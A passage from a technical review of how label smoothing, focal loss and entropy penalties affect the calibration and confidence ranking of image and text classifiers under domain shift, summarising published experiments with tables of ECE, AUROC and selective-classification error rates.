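Training can improve both calibration and ranking. Zhu and colleagues combined two techniques that steer training towards "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly alter the loss. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, this raised AUROC from 90.1% to 94.1% and lowered ECE from 3.83 to 0.45 points. On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, AUROC was 79.9% for cross-entropy and 85.2% for the flat solutions. They did not test label smoothing or focal loss on corrupted images, so it is unknown whether the gap between those two methods widens on such images.

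### The extra push on the largest logit

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, ran larger experiments and offered an explanation. They trained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and another network to label every pixel of the street scenes in Cityscapes. Within each task they varied only α, and they avoided data augmentation that alters the labels.

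Label smoothing could lower the error rate when a network had to classify every input. When networks could abstain on their less confident predictions, the smoothed ones soon did worse than the unsmoothed ones, and stronger smoothing did more harm. A user who tolerates 1% errors on ImageNet would have to reject nearly every image with any of the smoothed networks. In one street scene, the cross-entropy network and the smoothed network both misclassified part of the sidewalk as road. The cross-entropy network gave those predictions low confidence, while the smoothed network ranked them among its most confident.

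The explanation starts from the gradients. Let η_k again be the probability that class k is correct among inputs that look the same. Averaged over the possible labels, the gradient with respect to logit z_k is

cross-entropy: p_k − η_k

label smoothing: p_k − (1 − α)·η_k − α/K

Subtracting the first from the second leaves the part that smoothing adds, α·η_k − α/K. For the class that the network predicts, η_k is the chance that the prediction is right, 1 − P_error. The extra gradient on the largest logit is therefore

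α·(1 − P_error) − α/K

Training moves logits against the gradient, so a positive gradient on the largest logit pushes it down. With ten classes and α = 0.1, a prediction with a 5% chance of being wrong gets an extra downward push of 0.095 − 0.01 = 0.085, and one with a 70% chance of being wrong gets 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. The 0.01 is α/K, which is the same for every class and so doesn't affect the probabilities. If the network currently gives both predictions the same confidence, smoothing lowers its confidence in the reliable one more and tends to rank it below the unreliable one.

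Label smoothing would not damage the ranking of confidence in a network that fitted its targets perfectly. The ideal prediction under smoothing, (1 − α)·η_k + α/K, rises with the true class probability η_k, so it preserves the true order. The argument applies when the network fits some inputs better than others, so that predictions with the same confidence have different chances of being wrong.

The gradient argument also describes training, and a trained network may not show the effect on new data, so Xia and colleagues examined the logits on test images. Among predictions with the same confidence, the smoothed ResNet-50 had larger top logits when it was wrong than when it was right. The cross-entropy network had similar top logits in both cases. This fits the gradient argument well, though the tight clusters that Guo, Ross and colleagues blamed for confident errors could also contribute.

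#### The same calculation for the other losses

The gradients given earlier allow the same subtraction for focal loss and the entropy penalty. Suppose a network with ten classes gives 80% to one class, 15% to a second, and splits the remaining 5% evenly among the other eight. The table shows what each loss adds to the cross-entropy gradient on the largest logit when the label is the top class and when it is the second.

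| Loss | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Entropy penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Focal loss, γ = 3 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Only label smoothing treats the two cases very differently. The entropy penalty ignores the label, so it has the same effect on right and wrong answers with the same probabilities. Focal loss raises the right answer's probability less than cross-entropy does, because the network already does fairly well on it. It lowers the wrong answer's probability more, because a correct class at 15% gets a larger gradient than under cross-entropy. This is only one prediction at one moment in training, but it fits the small effect of focal loss on AUROC in the table from Zhu and colleagues.

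No such check exists for the entropy penalty, since Lee and Cheon, Zhu and colleagues and Xia and colleagues all left it out. By Lee and Cheon's reasoning, the penalty should do harm because it pulls predictions on familiar images towards the uniform distribution. By the gradient argument, it should do less harm than label smoothing. At β = 0.1 it also lets confidence on familiar inputs rise far higher than smoothing does, so crowding near a cap should be less of a problem. Testing the penalty alongside label smoothing would be a simple way to distinguish between the two explanations.

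### Sketches among the photographs

If the damage comes from inputs that a network fits badly, it should grow under domain shift. Xia and colleagues tested this by mixing 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 images from ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same 1,000 classes. They accepted only the most confident 10% of all answers, 9,088 in total. The last column below combines their counts for photographs and sketches.

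| Network and loss | Photos accepted | Wrong | Sketches accepted | Wrong | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, cross-entropy | 7,940 | 1.2% | 1,148 | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, α = 0.1 | 7,422 | 2.3% | 1,666 | 17.8% | 5.2% |
| ResNet-50, α = 0.2 | 6,808 | 3.3% | 2,280 | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| ResNet-50, α = 0.3 | 6,726 | 3.8% | 2,362 | 27.4% | 10.0% |
| Transformer, cross-entropy | 8,529 | 1.1% | 559 | 6.3% | 1.4% |
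| Transformer, α = 0.1 | 8,229 | 1.9% | 859 | 11.9% | 2.9% |
| Transformer, α = 0.2 | 7,927 | 2.5% | 1,161 | 13.9% | 3.9% |
| Transformer, α = 0.3 | 7,618 | 3.3% | 1,470 | 20.0% | 6.0% |

The error rates on sketches mix two effects. The smoothed networks accepted more sketches, which usually raises the error rate even when the confidence ranking is good. The photographs give cleaner evidence. The smoothed ResNet-50 with α = 0.1 accepted 518 fewer photographs than the cross-entropy network, which should have reduced its errors, yet it got 174 of its accepted photographs wrong, compared with 94 for the cross-entropy network. The overall error rate is also a fair comparison, because every network accepted the same number of answers in total. At α = 0.1, a common default, smoothing nearly tripled that rate for the ResNet-50 and doubled it for the transformer.

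Smoothing lowered the error rate on the full mixture, so worse accuracy doesn't explain this. A user who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the smoothed networks.

Label smoothing's worse results on photographs and sketches together are strong evidence that it damages the ranking of confidence under one kind of shift. The test uses only the order of the confidences, so it can't show whether they are calibrated.

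#### Film reviews

In the paper's appendix, Xia and colleagues extend the comparison to text. They trained two LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The one trained with label smoothing made fewer errors overall than the other but more among its most confident answers, as in the image tests.

However, this is weak evidence about ordinary practice. The experiment compared one smoothed network with one cross-entropy network, and it used α = 0.6, which sets the target for the correct class at only 70%. The test reviews came from the same source as the training reviews. Two small tests on tables of customer data showed a smaller effect in the same direction, but according to the paper, results on such small tasks may vary between training runs.

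### Logit normalisation

The pattern in the logits suggests a repair. If a smoothed network's errors have larger top logits than right answers of the same confidence, a score that penalises large top logits should move those errors down the list. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, had already proposed such a score, logit normalisation, for networks that someone else has trained. It subtracts the mean from the logits, giving v_k = z_k − mean(z), and then divides the largest by a measure of their overall size:

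score = max_k v_k / (Σ_k |v_k|^r)^(1/r)

The user chooses the exponent r on held-out labelled data. Xia and colleagues tried whole numbers from 1 to 8 and kept the one with the lowest average error rate over all thresholds. For the ResNet-50 with α = 0.2, this was r = 5.

An example with 1,000 classes shows what the division does. Let one image have top logits of 12 and 10, let another have 14 and 12, and set all the other logits to zero. Softmax gives them almost the same confidence, 87.6% and 88.0%. With r = 5, the normalised scores are 0.935 and 0.927, so the image with the larger logits now ranks lower. (Xia and colleagues prove a related result for adding the same amount to every logit. Subtracting the mean cancels a shift of that kind, so in practice the effect has to come from a rise in the largest logits, as here.)

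In a smoothed network, that reordering mostly moves errors down the ranking. On ImageNet and Cityscapes, normalisation removed most of the damage and brought the smoothed networks close to the cross-entropy ones, without losing the accuracy gained from smoothing. It made little difference to cross-entropy networks, whose top logits carry almost no extra information about errors once the confidence is known. These results may also explain why some accurate models in earlier surveys of published ImageNet classifiers were surprisingly bad at selective classification, and why normalisation helped only some of them. Many of the poor performers had been trained with label smoothing, which is so common on ImageNet that papers often don't mention it.

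Normalisation does not always repair the ranking. On one Cityscapes scene, a large mislabelled area stayed near the top. The paper reports the repair on photographs and street scenes, but not on the mixture with sketches, where the damage was greatest. The normalised score only ranks predictions, so a user who needs probabilities has to fit a separate calibrator to it.

Logit normalization cannot rank answers by confidence when there are only two classes. Once the mean is subtracted, the two logits are d and −d for some d, so the score is 2^(−1/r) for every input. A two-class film-review classifier trained with label smoothing therefore needs another remedy, and the simplest is to train it without smoothing.

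### Distance instead of probability

Replacing the top probability with another function of the outputs does not usually help detect a network's own errors. Xia and colleagues tried the entropy of the prediction and a score based on the sum of squared probabilities, and smoothing damaged both about as much as it damaged the top probability. It also badly damaged the energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. Researchers designed that score for OOD detection, and even without smoothing it was worse than the top probability at finding errors.

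Studies disagree about how label smoothing affects OOD detection, and the disagreement depends on which part of the network they use. In *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) measured how far an input lies from the nearest training example instead of using the softmax. They computed this distance using the activations of several layers, divided each layer's distance by its typical value for familiar inputs, and averaged the results. A large average marks the input as unfamiliar.

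Label smoothing usually makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. With α = 0.1, it raised AUROC in 26 of 31 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar data. For a network trained on house numbers, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images rose from 72% to 86%. The gain comes from the clustering of features that Müller and colleagues described, which also loses detail about familiar images. Smoothing pulls all inputs towards the training data, but it pulls familiar ones further, so the unfamiliar ones stand out more.

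Lee and Cheon measured a different score, on the kind of network output most users rely on, so this result does not contradict theirs. It does rule out the broader claim that smoothing destroys a network's ability to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs, because at least part of the information remains in the features when the top probability no longer shows it.

The distance score is an unreliable substitute, though. Bahri and colleagues used small networks trained for 10 or 20 epochs, and some of their "unfamiliar" sets were mirrored versions of the familiar images, which often still have a correct label. The score also did badly on some natural images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 38%, worse than guessing, while top probability reached 73%. The user must also store the training activations and search them for every new input, which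 loses much of the convenience that made label smoothing attractive.

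## Text classifiers under domain shift

Research on text has mostly measured calibration, whereas the tests on photographs and sketches covered only ranking. Label smoothing often lowers ECE on text from a new source. It may do this by making the network's confidence drop further on inputs it is likely to get wrong. Or it may lower confidence by about the same amount on every input, which brings confidence closer to accuracy once accuracy has fallen. The difference matters to users because a uniform reduction worsens calibration wherever the network was already well calibrated.

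Most of the studies use BERT or RoBERTa, two transformers pretrained on large collections of text to fill in hidden words. To make either one a classifier, researchers add a small output layer and train the model further on labelled examples (fine-tuning).

### BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned both networks on three tasks. They tested each one on familiar data and on a second dataset for the same task:

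- Natural language inference asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Training used SNLI, and the shifted test set was MNLI, which covers several kinds of speech and writing.
- Paraphrase detection asks whether two sentences mean the same. Training used pairs of questions from the website Quora (QQP), and the shifted set was pairs of tweets (TwitterPPDB).
- Commonsense reasoning asks for the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. Training used SWAG, and the shifted set was HellaSWAG, a harder dataset that exploits weaknesses of pretrained models.

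They trained with cross-entropy and with label smoothing at α = 0.1, which here sets the target for the correct class to 90% and divides the rest among the other classes. They also fitted a temperature for each model on familiar data. The table gives ECE in points before and after this scaling, computed with ten bins and averaged over five runs. The accuracies are for cross-entropy.

| Network and test set | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing |
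|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI (familiar) | 90.0% | 2.54 → 1.14 | 7.12 → 8.37 |
| BERT, QQP (familiar) | 90.3% | 2.71 → 0.97 | 6.33 → 8.16 |
| BERT, SWAG (familiar) | 79.4% | 2.49 → 0.85 | 10.01 → 10.89 |
| BERT, MNLI | 73.5% | 7.03 → 3.61 | 3.74 → 4.05 |
| BERT, TwitterPPDB | 87.6% | 8.51 → 7.15 | 6.30 → 5.78 |
| BERT, HellaSWAG | 34.5% | 12.62 → 12.83 | 5.73 → 5.34 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI (familiar) | 91.2% | 1.93 → 0.84 | 6.38 → 8.70 |
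| RoBERTa, QQP (familiar) | 91.1% | 2.33 → 0.88 | 6.11 → 8.69 |
| RoBERTa, SWAG (familiar) | 82.5% | 1.76 → 0.76 | 8.81 → 11.40 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 78.8% | 3.62 → 1.46 | 4.50 → 5.93 |
| RoBERTa, TwitterPPDB | 86.7% | 9.55 → 7.86 | 8.91 → 5.31 |
| RoBERTa, HellaSWAG | 41.7% | 11.93 → 11.22 | 2.14 → 2.23 |

On in-domain data, label smoothing made calibration worse every time. For RoBERTa on SWAG, it raised ECE from 1.76 to 8.81 points. On HellaSWAG, it instead lowered RoBERTa's ECE from 11.93 to 2.14 points. Under the milder shift to MNLI, smoothing helped BERT but slightly hurt RoBERTa. With a fitted temperature, cross-entropy was better calibrated than smoothing on MNLI for both networks.

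On HellaSWAG, temperature scaling did little to improve the calibration of RoBERTa trained with cross-entropy, because the model was already well calibrated on SWAG. The best temperature was 1.10 on SWAG but 2.77 on HellaSWAG. Desai and Durrett concluded that label smoothing is generally more effective out of domain, especially when the shift is strong.

Temperature scaling also raised the ECE of the smoothed models on every in-domain dataset, even though the temperatures were fitted on in-domain data. An underconfident model needs a temperature below 1, and these increases suggest that the fitted temperatures were above 1. The paper does not list the temperatures or explain the result, so the unscaled figures probably show the effect of smoothing more accurately.

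### A discount of about nine points

A fixed discount would produce just this pattern. Suppose that a network's mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by g points, and that smoothing lowers mean confidence by d points without changing the answers. The gap becomes g − d, which is smaller in size than g only if g is more than half of d. With a discount of 9 points, the cutoff is 4.5:

- An overconfidence of 2 points becomes an underconfidence of 7, so calibration gets much worse.
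- An overconfidence of 4 points becomes an underconfidence of 5, so little changes.
- An overconfidence of 12 points becomes an overconfidence of 3, so calibration gets much better.

This rule correctly predicts the direction of change in all 12 unscaled comparisons in the table. Label smoothing raised ECE in the seven cases where cross-entropy's ECE was below 4.5 points and lowered it in the other five.

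The next table also gives rough estimates of the discount for RoBERTa, based on the published figures. These estimates require three assumptions: cross-entropy is overconfident throughout, which the fitted temperatures support; smoothing is underconfident everywhere except on HellaSWAG; and smoothing left accuracy unchanged.

| Test set | Gap with cross-entropy | Gap with smoothing | Implied discount |
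|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | +1.9 | −6.4 | 8.3 |
| QQP (familiar) | +2.3 | −6.1 | 8.4 |
| SWAG (familiar) | +1.8 | −8.8 | 10.6 |
| MNLI | +3.6 | −4.5 | 8.1 |
| HellaSWAG | +11.9 | +2.1 | 9.8 |

On these assumptions, RoBERTa's mean confidence fell from 84% on SWAG to 54% on HellaSWAG with cross-entropy, and from 74% to 44% with label smoothing. Its confidence was therefore about 30 points lower on the harder questions with either loss.

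BERT fits less well, with implied discounts from 7 to 12 points. TwitterPPDB doesn't fit at all. A discount of 9 points would have removed nearly all of RoBERTa's ECE there, but it fell only from 9.55 to 8.91. Perhaps the smoothed model was overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others, which a single average gap can't describe. The labels may also contribute, since the dataset counts two tweets as paraphrases if they share a link.

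The formula for the ideal smoothed prediction implies a discount that grows with confidence, so an average confidence of 84% should fall by about 8 points and one of 54% by only 4. The larger drop on HellaSWAG could mean that smoothing makes the model somewhat more sensitive to difficulty. It could also come from smaller logits, since dividing logits by a constant lowers middling confidences more than extreme ones.

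### Confidence on right and wrong answers

Telling the two explanations apart requires measuring confidence separately on right and wrong answers, at several strengths of shift. If label smoothing makes a network more sensitive to difficulty, it should lower confidence more on wrong answers than on right ones, and more on hard datasets than on easy ones. If it applies a fixed discount, it should lower confidence about equally in all these cases.

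Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) published these measurements in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and T5, another pretrained transformer, on three tasks. For each task, they tested the models on one familiar dataset and two shifted ones. The table gives RoBERTa's mean confidence in percent, with cross-entropy before each arrow and label smoothing after it.

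| Test set | Accuracy | On right answers | On wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (familiar) | 85.9% | 97.6 → 88.1 | 87.4 → 79.3 |
| HANS | 54.2% | 97.3 → 88.5 | 92.4 → 85.0 |
| ANLI | 29.8% | 88.7 → 79.8 | 91.9 → 82.3 |
| Amazon food reviews (familiar) | 90.9% | 98.9 → 89.4 | 90.8 → 78.8 |
| SST-5, film reviews | 70.3% | 96.1 → 85.6 | 90.1 → 80.3 |
| SemEval, tweets | 56.0% | 93.0 → 84.5 | 87.3 → 78.1 |
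| Civil Comments (familiar) | 86.9% | 98.9 → 88.2 | 92.9 → 84.2 |
| Hate Speech, forum posts | 77.0% | 98.8 → 88.5 | 96.4 → 87.5 |
| Implicit Hate, tweets | 62.9% | 97.1 → 87.2 | 95.0 → 86.1 |

The results clearly support the view that label smoothing lowers confidence by a roughly fixed amount, regardless of how difficult the input is. Overall mean confidence fell by 8 to 10 points on every dataset, whether accuracy was 91% or 30%. In six of the nine cases, confidence fell slightly less on wrong answers than on right ones. The largest drop on wrong answers, 12 points, was on in-domain food reviews. If smoothing responded to difficulty, that drop should have been on one of the shifted sets. T5's mean confidence fell by a similar amount, 7 to 10 points.

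On ANLI, whose examples people wrote to fool language models, RoBERTa was more confident when wrong than when right, and this remained true with label smoothing. Smoothing lowered mean confidence by 9 points to 82%, which did little to correct an initial overconfidence of 61 points on a dataset where accuracy was 29%.

The same paper includes a sharper test, a shift to easier data. T5, trained to classify sentiment on the deliberately difficult DynaSent dataset, was 78% accurate there, 87% on Amazon reviews and 90% on the DSC dataset. Label smoothing lowered its mean confidence by 8.6 points on DynaSent and by 9.8 on each of the easier sets. On DSC this turned an overconfidence of 4.4 points into an underconfidence of 5.1, so calibration got slightly worse.

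#### Temperature scaling as a control

Chen and colleagues say that smoothing and temperature scaling each lower confidence almost equally on right and wrong answers. Their table supports this for smoothing but not for temperature scaling on familiar data. On the Amazon reviews, temperature scaling lowered RoBERTa's confidence by 7.6 points on right answers and 17.3 on wrong ones.

Temperature scaling can widen the gap between average confidence on correct and wrong answers without improving error detection, because it doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence. In a two-class task, T = 2 lowers a confidence of 99% to 91% and one of 90% to 75%. Wrong answers usually start with somewhat lower confidence, so they lose more points. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence of sensitivity to difficulty unless it grows by more than rescaling alone would produce. On familiar data, label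 smoothing did not widen the gap even that much.

Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than smoothing in eight of the 12 shifted comparisons in this study, which seems to contradict Desai and Durrett. Some of the printed ECEs are slightly smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which should be impossible, so small differences mean little. Most of the disagreement is probably due to how overconfident the models were on familiar data. In this study, RoBERTa was already overconfident by 10 points on MNLI, and the fitted temperature lowered mean confidence by about 10 points there and by 13 to 15 on HANS and ANLI. In Desai and Durrett's study, the models were hardly overconfident on familiar data, so the fitted temperature had little to correct, whereas smoothing lowers confidence by 9 points in either case.

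For comparison, Chen and colleagues also trained a second T5 to read each input with the first model's answer and predict whether the answer was right. On the Amazon reviews, mean confidence was 77% for right answers and 3% for wrong ones. On tweets, a considerable shift, it was 42% and 11%, so the gap remained, though smaller. Yet ECE was worse on both sets than without the second model, because confidence in right answers was far too low. The method also needs a large labelled set of its own, and on ANLI it still gave wrong answers more confidence than right ones.

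#### The ranking in text

Subtracting the same amount from every confidence would not change the ranking, but label smoothing clearly damaged the ranking on images. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) tested selective classification with BERT in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*. The table gives the percentage of accepted answers that were wrong, averaged over all thresholds, with cross-entropy before the arrow and label smoothing after it. The first three training sets are for language inference and the last two for paraphrase detection.

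| Training set | Familiar data | Other domains | Adversarial datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.78 → 2.70 | 23.34 → 22.42 | 32.40 → 31.70 |
| MNLI | 5.47 → 5.18 | 16.48 → 16.94 | 28.39 → 28.55 |
| DNLI | 7.36 → 5.13 | 53.59 → 53.04 | 51.85 → 53.67 |
| QQP | 2.00 → 2.08 | 31.72 → 27.92 | 60.90 → 61.92 |
| MRPC | 6.13 → 6.08 | 40.46 → 39.05 | 63.88 → 64.99 |

Label smoothing did slightly better in four of five cases on other domains. The results show no sign of the doubled and tripled error rates that Xia and colleagues found among the most confident answers on photographs and sketches. However, the measure is an average that also improves with accuracy, which the paper doesn't report separately for the smoothed models. Because the average covers every threshold, it could also hide higher error rates among the most confident answers. Fine-tuning usually lasts only a few passes through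 the data, which may leave little time for the tight clusters that form when image networks train for hundreds of passes.

### Training in English, testing in other languages

A change of language is a domain shift that can be small or large. Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, fine-tuned two multilingual transformers on English and tested them in up to 14 other languages. On natural language inference, the larger model, XLM-R, was worse calibrated for languages whose grammar is less like English (the correlation between similarity and ECE was −0.88). Swahili had the highest ECE, at 19.1 points, compared with 7.3 for English.

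The table gives XLM-R's ECE in English and its average ECE across the other languages. The temperatures were fitted on English data only, and α was 0.1.

| Task | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | Label smoothing, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference (XNLI) | 7.32 / 13.34 | 2.02 / 6.74 | 3.20 / 6.93 |
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 14.54 / 20.07 | 12.31 / 15.95 | 9.66 / 5.47 |
| Product ratings (MARC) | 7.15 / 9.65 | 2.75 / 4.22 | 5.36 / 7.93 |
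| Paraphrases (PAWS-X) | 1.93 / 4.28 | 0.81 / 2.29 | 4.83 / 3.37 |

On the paraphrase task, smoothing again hurts calibration in English and helps slightly elsewhere, as it did with RoBERTa's pattern of harm and gain. If smoothing left XLM-R underconfident in all the languages, the implied discount to its confidence is 6.8 points in English and 7.7 in the others. On product ratings, the discount seems to be only about 1.8 points, and is again nearly the same across languages. So the discount at α = 0.1 varies by task, even where it is stable within a task.

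In the foreign languages, temperature scaling had the lower error in four of the eight combinations of network and task, and label smoothing had the lower error in the other four. Smoothing's largest advantages were on XCOPA. Temperature scaling hardly helped there even in English, where only 100 examples were available to fit it, so the failure was not mainly due to the change of language. Fitting a separate temperature on each language's own examples did no better on this task.

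On natural language inference, labels in the new language did lower XLM-R's average ECE, from 6.74 points to 5.41 with cross-entropy and to 4.05 with label smoothing. About 500 labelled examples per language were enough.

### Focal loss and the entropy penalty

One broad comparison supports focal loss. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT with cross-entropy, label smoothing (α = 0.1), FLSD-53, Brier loss and MMCE, using six random seeds for each loss. They tested shifts from film reviews to restaurant reviews, from MNLI to SNLI, and from SWAG to HellaSWAG.

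Focal loss, label smoothing and MMCE gave better calibration overall than cross-entropy and Brier loss. Smoothed models had a lower ECE on shifted data than on familiar data, as one would expect if they started out underconfident. Models trained with focal loss were better calibrated on familiar than on shifted data, but their ECE was competitively low on both in all three tasks. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend focal loss for fine-tuning. It did worse on film reviews in Mukhoti and colleagues' experiments, where it made a much smaller network badly underconfident.

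The recommendation also rests on a test of how well confidence separates the two domains. The test measures the share of familiar inputs whose confidence is below the 95th percentile of confidence on shifted inputs, and focal loss had the lowest share. But like the AUROC test on noisy images, it gives better scores for low confidence on inputs that still have correct answers. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the scores were poor on two tasks because the models also predicted well on the new domain.

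They also recommend temperature scaling because it reduced ECE more on shifted data than on familiar data. But they compared the losses without temperature scaling, so it's unclear how much of focal loss's advantage over cross-entropy would remain if both had a fitted temperature. On clean images, most of it disappeared. The study also didn't vary the degree of shift or separate right answers from wrong ones, so focal loss might just be lowering confidence on all inputs.

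The entropy penalty has been tested much less on text. Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) compared it with label smoothing and other methods in *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, using RoBERTa on three tasks. On film reviews, ECE was 4.13 points with cross-entropy, 4.05 with the penalty and 3.75 with smoothing. On 20 Newsgroups, it was 9.51, 9.41 and 9.81, respectively. Brier loss had a lower ECE than all three on both datasets, at 2.95 and 7.06. With only a tenth of the training data, the penalty and smoothing helped somewhat more on film reviews, but hardly at all on 20 Newsgroups.

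These small effects are weak evidence about the entropy penalty at ordinary strengths. Kim and colleagues tuned β for accuracy and settled on 0.001, a hundredth of the value that Pereyra and colleagues preferred for CIFAR-10. At that strength, the penalty does not stop a network from becoming more confident until the logit gap reaches about 1,000, when confidence is already practically 100%. The study also did not test shifted data or focal loss.

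In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) argue that the entropy penalty reduces confidence uniformly, which can needlessly lower confidence that was justified. They apply the penalty only to artificial inputs, made by pushing the numerical representation of a training text far in the direction that most increases the loss. For familiar text, they add a second term that trains the network on blends of pairs of examples. They report that the combination beat earlier methods, including label smoothing and the ordinary entropy penalty, on calibration, error detection and out-of-distribution detection. This training takes more work than changing one term in the loss, but it rewards the network for treating strange inputs differently from familiar ones.

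### Typing errors and changed words

A script can add typing errors to a test set at any chosen rate, so text could have its own version of the graded corruptions in ImageNet-C. Researchers could then compare right and wrong answers on the same sentences at several strengths of shift. A search found no tests of the three losses that measured calibration under typing errors or ordinary word substitutions, though some may exist.

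Related work covers different problems. *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (2022) studies adversarial attacks, where words are changed specifically to fool the model. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) tries values of α up to 0.2 and finds 0.1 best, but its noise is in the training labels, and the input sentences are left intact.

The adversarial datasets in the study by Varshney and colleagues come closest to testing corrupted text. They include PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words in a different order, and Breaking NLI, which tests simple inferences about word meanings. Label smoothing made selective classification slightly worse on these sets in four of five cases. But reordering or replacing a word can change the correct answer, which a typing error normally doesn't. BERT also did so badly on PAWS, with average error rates above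 60% on a two-class task, that the choice of loss made little practical difference.

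## Natural image shifts before and after recalibration

On text, label smoothing lowered a network's confidence by roughly the same amount everywhere, which helped calibration where a shift had made the network overconfident and harmed it elsewhere. Roschewitz and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of the losses on images from new hospitals, scanners and regions. They also recalibrated every network in several ways, so their results help show whether the choice of loss still matters after recalibration, and whether that depends on the images used to recalibrate.

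### Eight tasks and 420 networks

| Task | Training images | Shifted test images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | Photographs of animals | Other subtypes of the same animals | 17 |
| Entity30 | Photographs in broad categories | Other subtypes in the same categories | 30 |
| CameLyon | Tissue slides from three hospitals | Slides from two other hospitals | 2 |
| CXR | Chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection | Chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR | 2 |
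| RETINA | Eye photographs from the US | Eye photographs from France and India | 5 |
| EMBED | Mammograms from one scanner | Five other scanners, and another image type from the first | 4 |
| iCam | Wildlife photographs from automatic cameras | Cameras in other places | 182 |
| DomainNet | Photographs of objects | Clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches | 345 |

For each task, Roschewitz and colleagues trained six architectures from random weights and fine-tuned four foundation models (large image encoders pretrained on broad data). For the four medical tasks, they also fine-tuned a biomedical foundation model. They trained every model with each of five losses: cross-entropy, focal loss, label smoothing at α = 0.05, an entropy penalty at β = 0.1, and label smoothing with the entropy penalty. They combined the resulting 420 networks with ten recalibration methods.

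A natural shift can harm calibration more than a corruption that reduces accuracy equally. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks on some subtypes of each class and tested them on others, as in Living17. On Living17 itself, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 56.8%, while its mean confidence fell only from 93.4% to 84.4%. Artificial corruptions that reduced accuracy by the same amount lowered its confidence by 19 points on average, about twice as much. A photograph of an unfamiliar dog breed is still a clear photograph, so it contains little that would lower the network's confidence.

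### Raw confidence

Among networks trained from random weights and not recalibrated, those trained with both label smoothing and the entropy penalty had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, their ECE was half that of networks trained with cross-entropy. Neither term alone was as consistent. Accuracy was similar for all five losses, so it does not explain the combination's advantage.

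Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that combining the two terms is key, but the combination also lowers confidence more than either term alone. From the gradients given earlier, a network with 17 classes, as in Living17, that perfectly fits a label known with certainty should settle at 99.9% confidence with the entropy penalty alone, 95% with label smoothing alone and 91% with both. Label smoothing alone would also give 91% at α ≈ 0.09, nearly twice the strength they used. They tested only one strength of each term, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of mixing the terms from the benefit of lowering confidence more. Networks trained with α = 0.1 and no entropy penalty would have been a useful control.

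Their plots include focal loss, but their text doesn't discuss it separately. The combination had the lowest raw ECE on seven tasks, so focal loss had the lowest on one at most. Zhang and colleagues give exact figures for focal loss on four natural shifts, three of them from the benchmark that includes CameLyon and iCam. The table shows ECE on shifted images, in points, before and after temperature scaling. FLSD-53 is again the version of focal loss with γ = 5 or 3.

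| Shift | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | FLSD-53 | Dual focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, other hospitals | 12.23 → 6.18 | 8.26 → 7.55 | 6.33 → 3.67 | 2.74 → 2.12 |
| iWildCam, other cameras | 14.99 → 3.61 | 8.60 → 5.98 | 7.82 → 7.69 | 6.97 → 3.57 |
| FMoW, satellite images of other regions | 41.94 → 5.70 | 33.64 → 6.91 | 28.72 → 4.09 | 26.59 → 4.30 |
| Office-Home, other image styles | 36.45 → 15.11 | not tested | 22.92 → 17.03 | 22.91 → 14.51 |

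Before scaling, every modified loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on every shift. After scaling, FLSD-53 did better than cross-entropy on two shifts and worse on two, and label smoothing did worse on all three where it was tested. Dual focal loss still had a lower ECE on all four, but on iWildCam the difference was only 0.04 points and its accuracy was four points lower.

Accuracy was a bigger problem for dual focal loss with pretrained transformers on Camelyon17. It cut the ECE of ViT-Small on the new hospital's slides from 16.27 to 9.15 points, but also lowered accuracy from 82% to 73%. A hospital would be unlikely to accept that loss of accuracy for better calibration. With Swin-Tiny, dual focal loss improved both ECE and accuracy.

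The scaled results may also make temperature scaling look better than it is. In a separate experiment on iWildCam, Zhang and colleagues' method correctly classified 64% of the validation images and 75% of the shifted test images, which would be odd if the validation images came from the training cameras. The benchmark includes a validation set from other cameras. If the temperatures were fitted on that set, they would already account for a change of location. On Office-Home, where the shift is a change of image style, scaled cross-entropy had an ECE of 3 points on the familiar styles and 15 on the new one.

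### After recalibration

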